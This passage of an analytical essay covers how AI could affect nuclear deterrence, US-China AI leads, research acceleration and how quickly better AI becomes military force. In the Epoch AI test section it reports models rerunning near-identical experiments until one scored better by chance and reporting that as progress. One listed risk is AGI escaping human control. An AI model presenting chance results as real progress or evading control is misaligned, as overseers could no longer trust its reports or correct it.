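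A partly successful disarming attack therefore matters more than the table of surviving warheads suggests. But the example assumes that a government would consider losing a few cities only a fifth as bad as losing many. No leader has had to make that choice, and a leader who did might well refuse to run a 10 percent risk over something worth only 20.

### Where Fearon sees the danger instead

Fearon expects the worst effects of AI on national security to come from terrorism and subversion. He worries less about states using biological and chemical weapons than about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents. States must fear retaliation and infecting their own people, but some individuals might not care about either. He says that if everyone could make a deadly and highly infectious disease, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

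He uses "subversion" to mean propaganda campaigns that make people distrust each other and their governments. He doubts that AI could persuade a whole country to believe whatever the AI's owner wanted. He expects more division and scepticism, which would make it harder for a society to act together, including on the problems that AI causes.

Great powers share an interest in keeping dangerous biological tools from terrorists, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But the same tools have enormous medical benefits, and governments would struggle to monitor who was using them and for what purpose. Fearon is even less hopeful about cooperation on propaganda, because states themselves would be tempted to use it.

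### Whether a rival could adapt in time

Winter-Levy and Lalwani account for takeoff speed by comparing how quickly AI gives a leader new military advantages with how quickly a threatened state can respond. If the advantages arrive faster than the response, a window of vulnerability opens. They concede that a very fast takeoff could leave adversaries less time to adapt, and Lalwani says this could change the calculation about nuclear deterrence. A slow takeoff could also open such a window if the threatened government was slow to act.

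Suppose a leader needs 24 months to develop and build a system that threatens its rival's nuclear forces. The rival notices after 6 months and needs another 12 to protect itself, so it is safe 6 months before the system is ready. If AI lets the leader finish in 9 months and the rival responds no faster, the rival is vulnerable for 9 months. If the rival's own AI lets it protect itself in 6 months instead of 12, it is vulnerable for only 3.

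The rival might also become vulnerable without knowing it. Winter-Levy points out that a large network of sensors or a missile shield would be visible while the leader was building it, but better analysis of intelligence the leader had already collected might go unnoticed.

They still expect a leader to face severe limits. It would have to overcome difficult physical problems, and armed forces usually take much longer to test and adopt a technology than scientists take to invent it. A leader might also decline to use its advantage, as the United States did during its nuclear monopoly. At times from the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, but never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

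Even if deterrence survives, protecting it could be dangerous. A state that feared losing contact with its forces might let junior officers decide when to launch. A state that feared its weapons would be detected might move them faster or communicate with them less. Each measure would make retaliation more certain but also make an accident more likely. In a fast takeoff, governments might have to adopt several of these measures within months, with little time to make them safe.

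### The case that superintelligence could defeat deterrence

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead in superintelligence could be decisive even against a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues cite him among writers who worry that AI might locate and destroy a rival's hidden nuclear forces or build an impenetrable missile defence. He also expects superintelligence to be extremely good at hacking, which might stop a rival from using its weapons. He argues that a short lead could be worth decades of ordinary military progress. Countries design their nuclear forces to survive the weapons they expect to face, so forces that are safe from today's sensors might not be safe from sensors thirty years more advanced.

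In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example by using a cyberweapon to destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overcome its adversaries' nuclear weapons, and would control their fate completely. They suggest that AI might create a strategic monopoly by finding hidden nuclear forces or perfecting missile defence.

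The first level, subnuclear dominance, is a problem for Fearon's argument even if the second is impossible. A threat of nuclear war is believable when a country's survival is at stake, but much less believable over a trade dispute, a small island or an untraceable cyberattack. A leader with subnuclear dominance could win many such contests, one at a time. Fearon would reply that the leader's rival could still resist on anything it considered vital. Winter-Levy adds that sanctions, propaganda and cyberattacks have a poor record of coercing nuclear states.

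Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also argue that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation and might produce weapons that nobody can foresee. Fearon can explain why each known method of attack is difficult, but he can't do this for a method no human has thought of. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* accepts that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that could overwhelm any enemy system.

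Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could undermine deterrence even without unknown weapons. He thinks a disarming attack is physically possible but has so far been too expensive. In his example, the defence loses because an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the other side's missiles still cost $1 million, the defence would win. He expects that by the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and produce.

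But a tenfold saving would reduce the interceptor's price only to $1 million, the same as the missile's. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold saving. The other side could also add decoys, which Winter-Levy says are often much cheaper than interceptors. Pimpale's general argument that cost could weaken countermeasures is more convincing. A defender can always add more weapons and hiding places, but it might not be able to afford this for ten years if its rival could counter each one for less. A persistent lead in a slow takeoff could then threaten deterrence as much as a sudden lead in a fast one.

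### Whether a leader could be confident enough

Rendall and colleagues doubt that people can usefully predict what a superintelligence could do. They quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that it would have powers traditionally attributed to gods. Rendall and colleagues add that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas speculating about how humans might defeat them.

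This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain that deterrence will survive, but it gives equally little support to the prediction that deterrence will fail. Fearon objects that we can't usefully discuss policy if we may imagine AI doing anything physics allows. He adds that racing for such powers would make little sense, because people couldn't trust even their own government with them.

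The leading power's ignorance matters as much as its rival's. To attack, it would have to be confident that its plan would work, and humans who couldn't understand the plan would have to trust the AI. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president might not believe it, or might believe it but not be sure enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons.

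Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, goes further and finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike. His example of brilliant strategy is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which succeeded but could have ended with the attacking army surrounded. He says an AI might find the best available strategy, but using it would still be a gamble.

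A slow takeoff gives the leader years to compare its AI's predictions with what happens and learn how far to trust them, but it also gives its rival years to protect its forces. In a very fast takeoff, the rival may not have time to adapt, but the leader has little time to learn whether its AI is right. A disarming attack therefore requires the leader to become confident faster than its rival can change its defences. Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani think this is very unlikely. Their opponents think superintelligence might make it possible, for example by building up a record of correct predictions within weeks. But that record could not include the attack itself, and the consequences of being wrong would be enormous.

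The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the winner of an AI race won't rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives. If deterrence doesn't survive, it argues, the world is in grave danger whoever wins, because countries will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

### How a false belief could cause an attack

The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than how fast AI is actually advancing. If leaders think a rival will soon be able to disarm them, they may attack its AI programme while they still can, even if their nuclear weapons were never at risk. He compares this to Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation.

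In the crisis game described earlier, a government whose forces would survive an attack had much less reason to strike first than one whose forces wouldn't. A government that wrongly believes its forces are vulnerable will act as if they were. Its rival may see this and become more willing to strike too.

Fearon thinks a leader who believed a first strike would work better would probably not plan one in peacetime. He considers mutual fear in a crisis the more likely danger. Pimpale expects the effects to begin before any new system is finished. If great powers merely came to believe that AI would weaken their deterrents, they might build more weapons, allow less time for decisions and plan to launch on warning of an attack.

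Mueller is not especially pessimistic. He writes that leaders usually avoid risks they can see, and the danger of a major war between great powers is obvious. China might also prefer to let the United States build advanced AI first and then copy it. He worries more about sabotage and other small attacks that look safe but could escalate. However, he doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumes that armed forces would need more than a few years to adopt it widely. A takeoff lasting months would give governments much less time to correct a mistaken fear.

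He advises a country that is ahead in AI not to exaggerate what AI will do for its military power. Its government may have little control over such exaggeration, since AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims to attract investors.

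## How fast AI is advancing and how large the leads are

Outside measurements, which help check AI companies' claims about their progress, gave more support by late 2026 to predictions of a fast takeoff than to predictions of one dominant power. AI was clearly speeding up AI research at one leading company, but the United States and China were still only months apart.

### The length of tasks AI can do

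METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

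At that pace, time horizons grow about tenfold a year. By around September 2028, models would complete half of all tasks that take a person a year of work, or about 2,000 hours.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A 27-hour horizon might actually be 12 hours or 62, although this would move the date of any forecast by only about four months.

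The same uncertainty affected the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who guessed in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, she called this guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from there, it would have exceeded 60 hours by November. Instead, tests on METR's newer and harder tasks gave a figure close to her original guess.

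A steady doubling time isn't enough to estimate how long a takeoff would last. We would also need to know what time horizon an AI needs to replace human researchers, and whether the doublings will get faster as it approaches that point. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call these two unknowns huge weaknesses of forecasts based on time horizons. They aren't sure that any finite horizon would be enough even to replace human programmers.

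Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily reward a model for correct answers. Progress on harder-to-check work may be slower. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

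### How much faster research is going at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about an intelligence explosion comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main finding was that AI capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would soon stop further acceleration.

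Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers catch up. METR says much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, changed its predictions mainly because of METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4 percent under even their most aggressive model.

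They now all expect that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at almost every task before 2028. If both predictions came true, much of the takeoff would happen within about a year.

Their simplest method extends the recent trend in a straight line and predicts automated research by the end of 2027 without further acceleration. Another method keeps only the runs of their existing model that match METR's estimate, and its median date is February 2027. That date deserves less trust because the model failed to predict the present speed-up, and the group couldn't say exactly why.

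### How AI can speed up research and still fail at it

In October 2026, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI seemed to point the other way. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on an AI chip and had to do the whole project itself, from first idea to final analysis.

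GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both reran almost identical experiments until one scored better by chance, then reported that score as progress. Newer models that probably knew the published method from their training also fell short, so they must have had trouble carrying out ideas as well as finding them.

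All these results can be true because a company can use AI for part of a project. Suppose AI instantly does 41 percent of the work in a research project, such as writing code and fixing errors, and humans do the rest at their usual speed. The project then takes 59 percent as long, so research goes 1.7 times as fast, even though the AI couldn't have completed the project alone. Making research ten times as fast this way would require AI to do 90 percent of the work. If AI never learned to do the last fifth of the work, which might include choosing what to study and judging the results, research could never go more than five times as fast.

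Anthropic also has better models than those Owen and Bye tested. According to Mowshowitz, public models alone show a jump when the company announced Claude Mythos but otherwise little change in pace, and the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Owen and Bye themselves think progress has been exceptionally fast.

### Whether the speed-up will keep growing

A company could automate all of its research without starting an intelligence explosion. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop behind such an explosion into three steps. Better AI has to provide more research labour, that labour has to speed up research without a matching increase in chips, and faster research has to improve AI enough to start the next round. If the loop is too weak, progress speeds up once and then stops accelerating.

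He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for the first step, because a moderate improvement in AI produced a large increase in useful labour. The second step is less certain. A doubling of speed without a matching increase in chips rules out the strictest claims that computing power limits research, but computing power could still become a limit later. Some of the best ideas might also work only in larger models, which a company can't train without more chips.

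The second step now seems stronger than the earlier arithmetic based on Aschenbrenner's estimates suggested. That arithmetic implies that a 1.7-fold speed-up would take about 24 times the research effort. Either Anthropic's AI already does far more research than its human staff, or extra labour speeds up progress more than Aschenbrenner assumed.

Davidson calls the case for an intelligence explosion stronger than before but far from settled. Even without one, he expects full automation of AI research to make AI progress two to three times faster.

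### How far China is behind

Many published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI are percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record low of about 3 percent.

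But by December, Chinese models looked much further behind. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), the AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) cites a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came 12th with 47, or 28 percent fewer. The firm had made its tests harder in late October, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version.

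Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has equal steps like a thermometer's. Two models that answer 97 and 94 percent of questions correctly look almost equal, but the second makes twice as many mistakes, and harder questions might show a wide gap between them. Percentages therefore can't show whether China is a month or a year behind.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October the best model whose weights anyone could download, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed American models from six or seven months earlier. This comparison covers only cybersecurity, and some of the scores rest on few tests. Other estimates are similar. 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts the gap at 3 to 12 months.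 In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that it could reach nine months.

The leading American companies are much closer to one another. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first on Epoch AI's general index with 169 points, and Google had 166. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the top score can rise five points in a month, a three-point gap probably amounts to a lead of only a few weeks.

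The gap between the two countries seems to have narrowed until about the summer of 2026 and widened somewhat since. The evidence of widening is weaker, because the clearest sign appeared when Artificial Analysis changed its tests. 祁 thinks the new tests revealed a difference that was already there, since they put more weight on long, difficult work.

### What the gap in months leaves out

Epoch AI's figure shows how long ago American models were as good as GLM-5.3 is now. The lead depends on how long China will need to reach America's present ability, which may be longer than that figure if progress has sped up. If American companies advanced at twice the ordinary rate over the past seven months, a Chinese company advancing at the ordinary rate would need 14 months to cover the same ground.

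The figure also compares only released models. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and its Chinese rival releases everything immediately, a seven-month gap between their public models means a ten-month gap between the best models each has. Withholding a model also makes it harder to copy, because outsiders can't train their own models on its outputs.

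Such distillation seems to be common. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and other records found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs for training (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic again blamed distillation for how quickly Chinese companies were closing the gap.

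tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese AI's abilities into those that come from China's own chips, data and researchers, and those that come from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips or spying. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. If Chinese companies mostly copy, they would slow down too. If they mostly rely on their own work, they would soon catch up and could then overtake.

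Export controls restrict the chips China can use for either purpose. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The true imbalance may be smaller, because Chinese companies also use computers abroad. Trade data also suggest that smugglers have brought about $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

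Tighter controls could slow Chinese companies considerably. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects each one to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would advance at half its former speed or less.

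However, trouble at one company might not slow China as a whole. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading AI companies in the United States but dozens of strong ones in China, which take turns leading.

### Lead and speed together

Multiplying the lead by the research speed-up gives the gap in ordinary years of progress. The table assumes that the follower steals nothing and goes through the same speed-up later. The twofold speed-up is METR's estimate for Anthropic, the threefold is the top of Davidson's range for automation without an explosion, and the tenfold is Aschenbrenner's.

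| Lead | Research 2 times faster | Research 3 times faster | Research 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months: near-equals | 3 months: near-equals | 10 months: near-equals, but only just |
| 7 months | 1.2 years: several powers, with a clear leader | 1.8 years: several powers, with a clear leader | 5.8 years: one dominant power is possible |
| 12 months | 2 years: several powers, with a clear leader | 3 years: several powers, but followers are in danger | 10 years: one dominant power is likely if it can use its lead in time |

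The outcomes are rough judgements. For comparison, GPT-2 and GPT-4, which Aschenbrenner likens to a preschooler and a high schooler, came out four years apart. A larger gap than that might let one power dominate, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that dominance would take more.

In late 2026, the United States and China are probably closest to the table's cell for a seven-month lead and a two-fold speed-up, which suggests there would be several AI powers. The leading American companies are in the top row, so none of them is likely to dominate the others unless the speed-up becomes much larger than ten-fold or one company's speed-up starts well before the rest.

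One country would end up dominant only if research became several times faster than it is now and the leader stopped its rivals from copying. Lifland and colleagues doubt that the leader could prevent copying. If an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its researchers, they expect that China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. But China would still have fewer chips to run it on.

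### Leads in invention and adoption

A country can be first to build a powerful AI and still gain less from it than a rival that uses AI more widely. In *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026), Jacob Stokes argues that building AGI wouldn't automatically make the United States or China dominant. The country that built it would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes this might not work at all.

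He lists five ways that AGI could change the balance of power:

- It could increase economic growth and production.
- It could give a country more influence over what people around the world read and believe.
- It could provide new military capabilities.
- It could escape human control or pursue goals its makers didn't intend.
- It could change politics within each country.

A lead in invention helps with only some of these, and the fourth could harm the leader first. Economic growth depends heavily on adoption. If the United States invented a system seven months before China but took 24 months to put it into wide use, while China took 12, China would have its own version in wide use five months before the United States did.

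China may be well placed to do this. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley's. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that China puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries. Chinese models can also be up to 17 times cheaper on one popular platform, according to 虎嗅网.

This matters most in a slow takeoff, when both countries have years to adopt each generation of AI. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that AI will always spread at the pace of people and institutions, however quickly companies invent it. AI research is the main exception, because a company can use a new model for its own research as soon as it has one. In a fast takeoff, the inventor could therefore pull far ahead in AI while both countries' factories and offices still used older systems.

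Stokes describes four phases of the competition: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. If Lifland and colleagues are right, one country could reach the second or third phase in 2027. The best evidence would be in unreleased models and confidential company data, so the other country might not find out until later, or might wrongly believe it had happened.

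## How long it takes to turn better AI into military force

A country that reached superintelligence in secret would at first have no new weapons. It would have to design them, test them, build them in large numbers and teach its forces to use them. The time this takes is the fielding lag. A country with a lead of months can become dominant only if it can field something decisive before its rivals catch up or build a defence.

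Armed forces have been slow to adopt technologies as broad as AI. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) examines electricity, which, like AI, had uses in almost every industry. The electric dynamo dates from 1871, but electricity didn't play a notable part in a major war until 1914, and armies and navies kept finding new uses for it for decades afterwards. Factories were also slow to benefit, because swapping a steam engine for an electric motor saved little until owners rebuilt the whole plant so that each machine had its own motor.

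Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on this work to question whether a leader could quickly turn better AI into military dominance. Even if AI made adoption ten times faster, a forty-year process would still take four years, which is longer than any lead now foreseeable. But Ding and Dafoe describe how long it took to change whole armed forces, and a leader might need only one or two decisive weapons.

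### From design to trained forces

AI could shorten design more than any other stage of developing a weapon, because designers work mainly with information. But design often takes only a small part of the total time. In 1940 an American company finished the first airframe of the P-51 Mustang fighter about 100 days after signing the contract, yet the plane didn't see combat until 1942.

Testing depends more on the physical world. Forethought expects simulations to replace many experiments in fields such as materials science and robotics, and expects AI to plan the remaining experiments far better and run more of them in parallel. But in a more pessimistic model it tries, extra researchers soon have little useful to do except wait for results. Multiplying research effort by ten million then makes progress only about 13 times faster, and Forethought concedes that under that model its case for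 a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

Forethought also argues that fast-moving fields can make up for slow ones, since overall progress is an average. This applies less to weapons, because a missile isn't ready until the component that takes longest to develop is ready. A government could skip some tests, but the weapon might then fail in combat. To save money, the US Navy barely tested the torpedo that its submarines carried into the Second World War. The torpedo ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the navy took almost two years to fix it.

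The next delay comes from factories and materials. AI can plan a factory, find substitutes for scarce metals and schedule deliveries, but someone still has to pour the concrete and make the machine tools. Each weapon then takes time to build, though workers and robots get faster with practice.

The last stage is training and doctrine (how forces fight). *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of tanks, which Britain introduced in the First World War but Germany adopted more systematically in the Second. Kasapoglu writes in *Ukraine's Drone War* that the main change in Ukraine has been in how forces combine drones, sensors, software and human command, more than in the drones themselves. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) treats getting troops to trust military AI and use it responsibly as a separate challenge from acquiring it.

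Software that fits into an existing force can get through these stages quickly because no one has to build new aircraft to use it. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, and Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that it used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes.

The table shows how the stages might add up. The figures, in months, are invented for illustration.

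| Stage | Without advanced AI | AI designs a weapon that needs a new factory | AI adapts a weapon that existing factories can make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Testing | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Factories and materials | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Production | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Training and doctrine | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 48 | 24 | 6 |

Four years would already be quick for a complex weapon. The American F-35 fighter took about 14 years from its main development contract to its first operational squadron. Instant design alone would cut the total in the first column only from 48 months to 36. A government in a hurry could save more time by overlapping stages, for example by building the factory before testing was complete, but it might then have to rebuild the factory or discard faulty weapons.

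### A nine-month lead

Suppose the leader gets a powerful new AI in month 0, and the follower gets one just as good in month 9. The follower then needs another 12 months to build a defence against whatever the leader is making.

| | 24-month fielding lag | Six-month fielding lag |
|---|---|---|
| Follower matches the leader's original AI | Month 9 | Month 9 |
| Leader's new force is ready | Month 24 | Month 6 |
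| Follower's defence is ready | Month 21 | Month 21 |
| Time the follower spends without a defence against the new force | None | 15 months |
| Time rivals have to attack before the new force is ready | 24 months | 6 months |

If the leader takes 24 months to turn better AI into weapons, the follower has the AI it needs 15 months before those weapons are ready and finishes its defence with three months left. Several powers can therefore survive even if the takeoff lasted only weeks.

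With a six-month lag, the leader has its new force three months before the follower has comparable AI. The leader can dominate if it can disarm the follower or force it to submit within the next 15 months, and if the threat of nuclear retaliation doesn't deter it. But the leader is vulnerable for the first six months, when its AI is ahead but its forces are no stronger than before. A rival whose spies discovered the project in month 3 would have three months left to attack. With the longer lag, rivals have more time to attack but less reason to, because they can expect to be able to defend themselves.

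A follower can still be vulnerable when the fielding lag is longer than the lead. By Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's condition, with the fielding lag as the attack time, the follower is safe only if the lag is longer than the lead plus the time needed for a defence, which here is 21 months. If the lag were 15 months, the leader's force would be ready six months before the follower's defence, even though the follower had already caught up in software. If both sides had a 24-month lag and the follower had no easier defence than copying the leader's weapon, it would have no defence until month 33.

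AI may also keep improving while the factories are being built. A follower nine months behind would then reach the leader's month 0 level in month 9, when the leader already has better AI. This matters less for the weapons themselves, because the leader has to settle on a design before it can build a factory. If it does so in month 1, the follower can work out the same design in month 10. But the leader can keep improving the weapons' software, and its AI will give its generals better advice.

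### How fast factories have grown

The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled every year on average. The country managed this partly by moving workers, metal and factories out of civilian industry, and carmakers almost stopped making cars. New plants still took years to reach full speed. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber factory in the spring of 1941, but the plant didn't reach its peak rate of about one bomber an hour until 1944.

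Production has recently grown at very different rates for different weapons. Ukraine made a few thousand drones in 2022 and more than two million in 2024, largely by assembling commercial parts, many of them Chinese. Its output doubled about every three months. American production of artillery shells rose from about 14,000 a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 to about 40,000 three years later, doubling about every two years. In January 2026 Lockheed Martin agreed to increase annual production of PAC-3 missile interceptors from about 600 to 2,000 over seven years, which would double output about every four years.

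Much of the difference comes from what factories can already make. Ukraine's drones used motors, batteries and cameras that other industries were already buying by the million, whereas an interceptor needs specialised parts from a few suppliers. Even cheap drones are hard to mass-produce without a parts industry nearby. The US Army wants at least a million small drones by 2028, but America doesn't yet make them on anything like that scale.

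If a drone swarm were enough to defeat its rivals, a country that led in AI by months might be able to field one before they caught up, but a missile shield would probably take years.

### How fast an AI-run industry could grow

AI could also speed up the building of factories, first by directing human workers and later by running robots that make more robots. *The industrial explosion*, a Forethought essay, estimates that the first stage could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the essay's next stage, robots replace the workers, and a fully automated industry using current physical technology could copy itself about once a year.

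Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure with a different method in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses official tables of what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017. From these he calculates how fast the whole system could expand if it made its own robot workers and reinvested all its output. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

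These rates describe an economy that is already automated. Binder expects an economy starting from today's factories to take several years to double its total output, because robots and the machine tools that make them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. The prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors competed for machinery and construction workers.

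Binder is less optimistic than *The industrial explosion* about the first few years, partly because he assumes that nobody invents better production methods. Superintelligence would presumably invent some, so his estimate is cautious if superintelligence exists. But he also assumes that AI can do all the work humans do, and he wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to being able to.

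Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year would give the leader four times its rival's production. By the same arithmetic, a nine-month head start gives it only about 1.7 times as much, and much less in the early years, when growth is slower. An industrial explosion could make a lead of several years decisive, but a leader only a few months ahead would need to produce its decisive weapon some other way.

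### Behind in software, ahead in factories

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* concedes that even if superintelligence worked out how to build a missile defence that could stop a nuclear retaliation, the speed of construction might still depend on a country's "preexisting industrial capacity". It also warns that many countries rely on Chinese manufacturers for important drone and robot parts, which China could withhold in a crisis.

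China's manufacturing advantage over the United States depends heavily on the measure. Chinese manufacturers produce about 1.7 times as much as American ones by value. According to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 and American factories about 34,000. The US Navy has estimated that China's shipbuilding capacity is about 230 times as large as America's.

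The last column of the table shows how long a head start the United States would need to match China if US output doubled every year while China's stayed the same.

| | China's size relative to the United States | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing, by value | 1.7 times | 9 months |
| Industrial robots installed in 2024 | 8.7 times | 3.1 years |
| Shipbuilding capacity | 230 times | 7.8 years |

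The first row is the best measure of what China could convert to war production, and it shows the smallest Chinese advantage. The shipbuilding figure exaggerates China's military advantage because most of those shipyards build merchant vessels, and America's few shipyards include some that make very advanced submarines. But factories can't switch freely between products, so the figures for particular industries matter in the first year or two.

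A follower with better factories could field a new weapon first. Suppose the leader again needs 24 months, but a follower nine months behind needs only 12. The follower's weapons are ready in month 21, three months before the leader's. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the similar possibility that a country loses the race to AGI but wins the race to industrial dominance.

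Ding and Dafoe offer some historical support. Russia was the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to take full advantage of electrification. Its electricity production per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. However, Ding and Dafoe emphasize a strong civilian base in the new technology itself, including engineers and infrastructure. For AI, that base includes chips and data centres, where the United States is well ahead of China.

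### RAND on numbers and quality

In January 2026 RAND published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a study by Zachary Burdette and six co-authors. The four competitions are between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber attack and cyber defence. Burdette et al. (2026) suggest that the American military use AI to field larger numbers, deceive its enemies, give local commanders more freedom and make its networks more resilient.

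Their argument about numbers uses Lanchester's square law, a model of combat from the First World War. It measures a force's strength as its quality multiplied by the square of its size. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives the example of 300 excellent autonomous jets facing 950 simpler ones, with each excellent jet nine times as lethal. The strengths are

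300² × 9 = 810,000

950² × 1 = 902,500

The larger force wins, and about 300 of its aircraft survive. Germany's first jet fighter had roughly the same ninefold advantage over the P-51, and RAND suggests that no side could get a much larger one against a sophisticated opponent. Superintelligence might exceed that limit, because the limit comes from competition between human designers.

AI makes it cheaper to field many aircraft, because an aircraft without a pilot needs no cockpit, ejection seat or pilot training, and an air force can store it for years, like a missile. According to ScienceBlog, RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. The same budget would buy 4.7 times as many robotic fighters, enough under the square law to beat crewed jets that are each up to 22 times as lethal.

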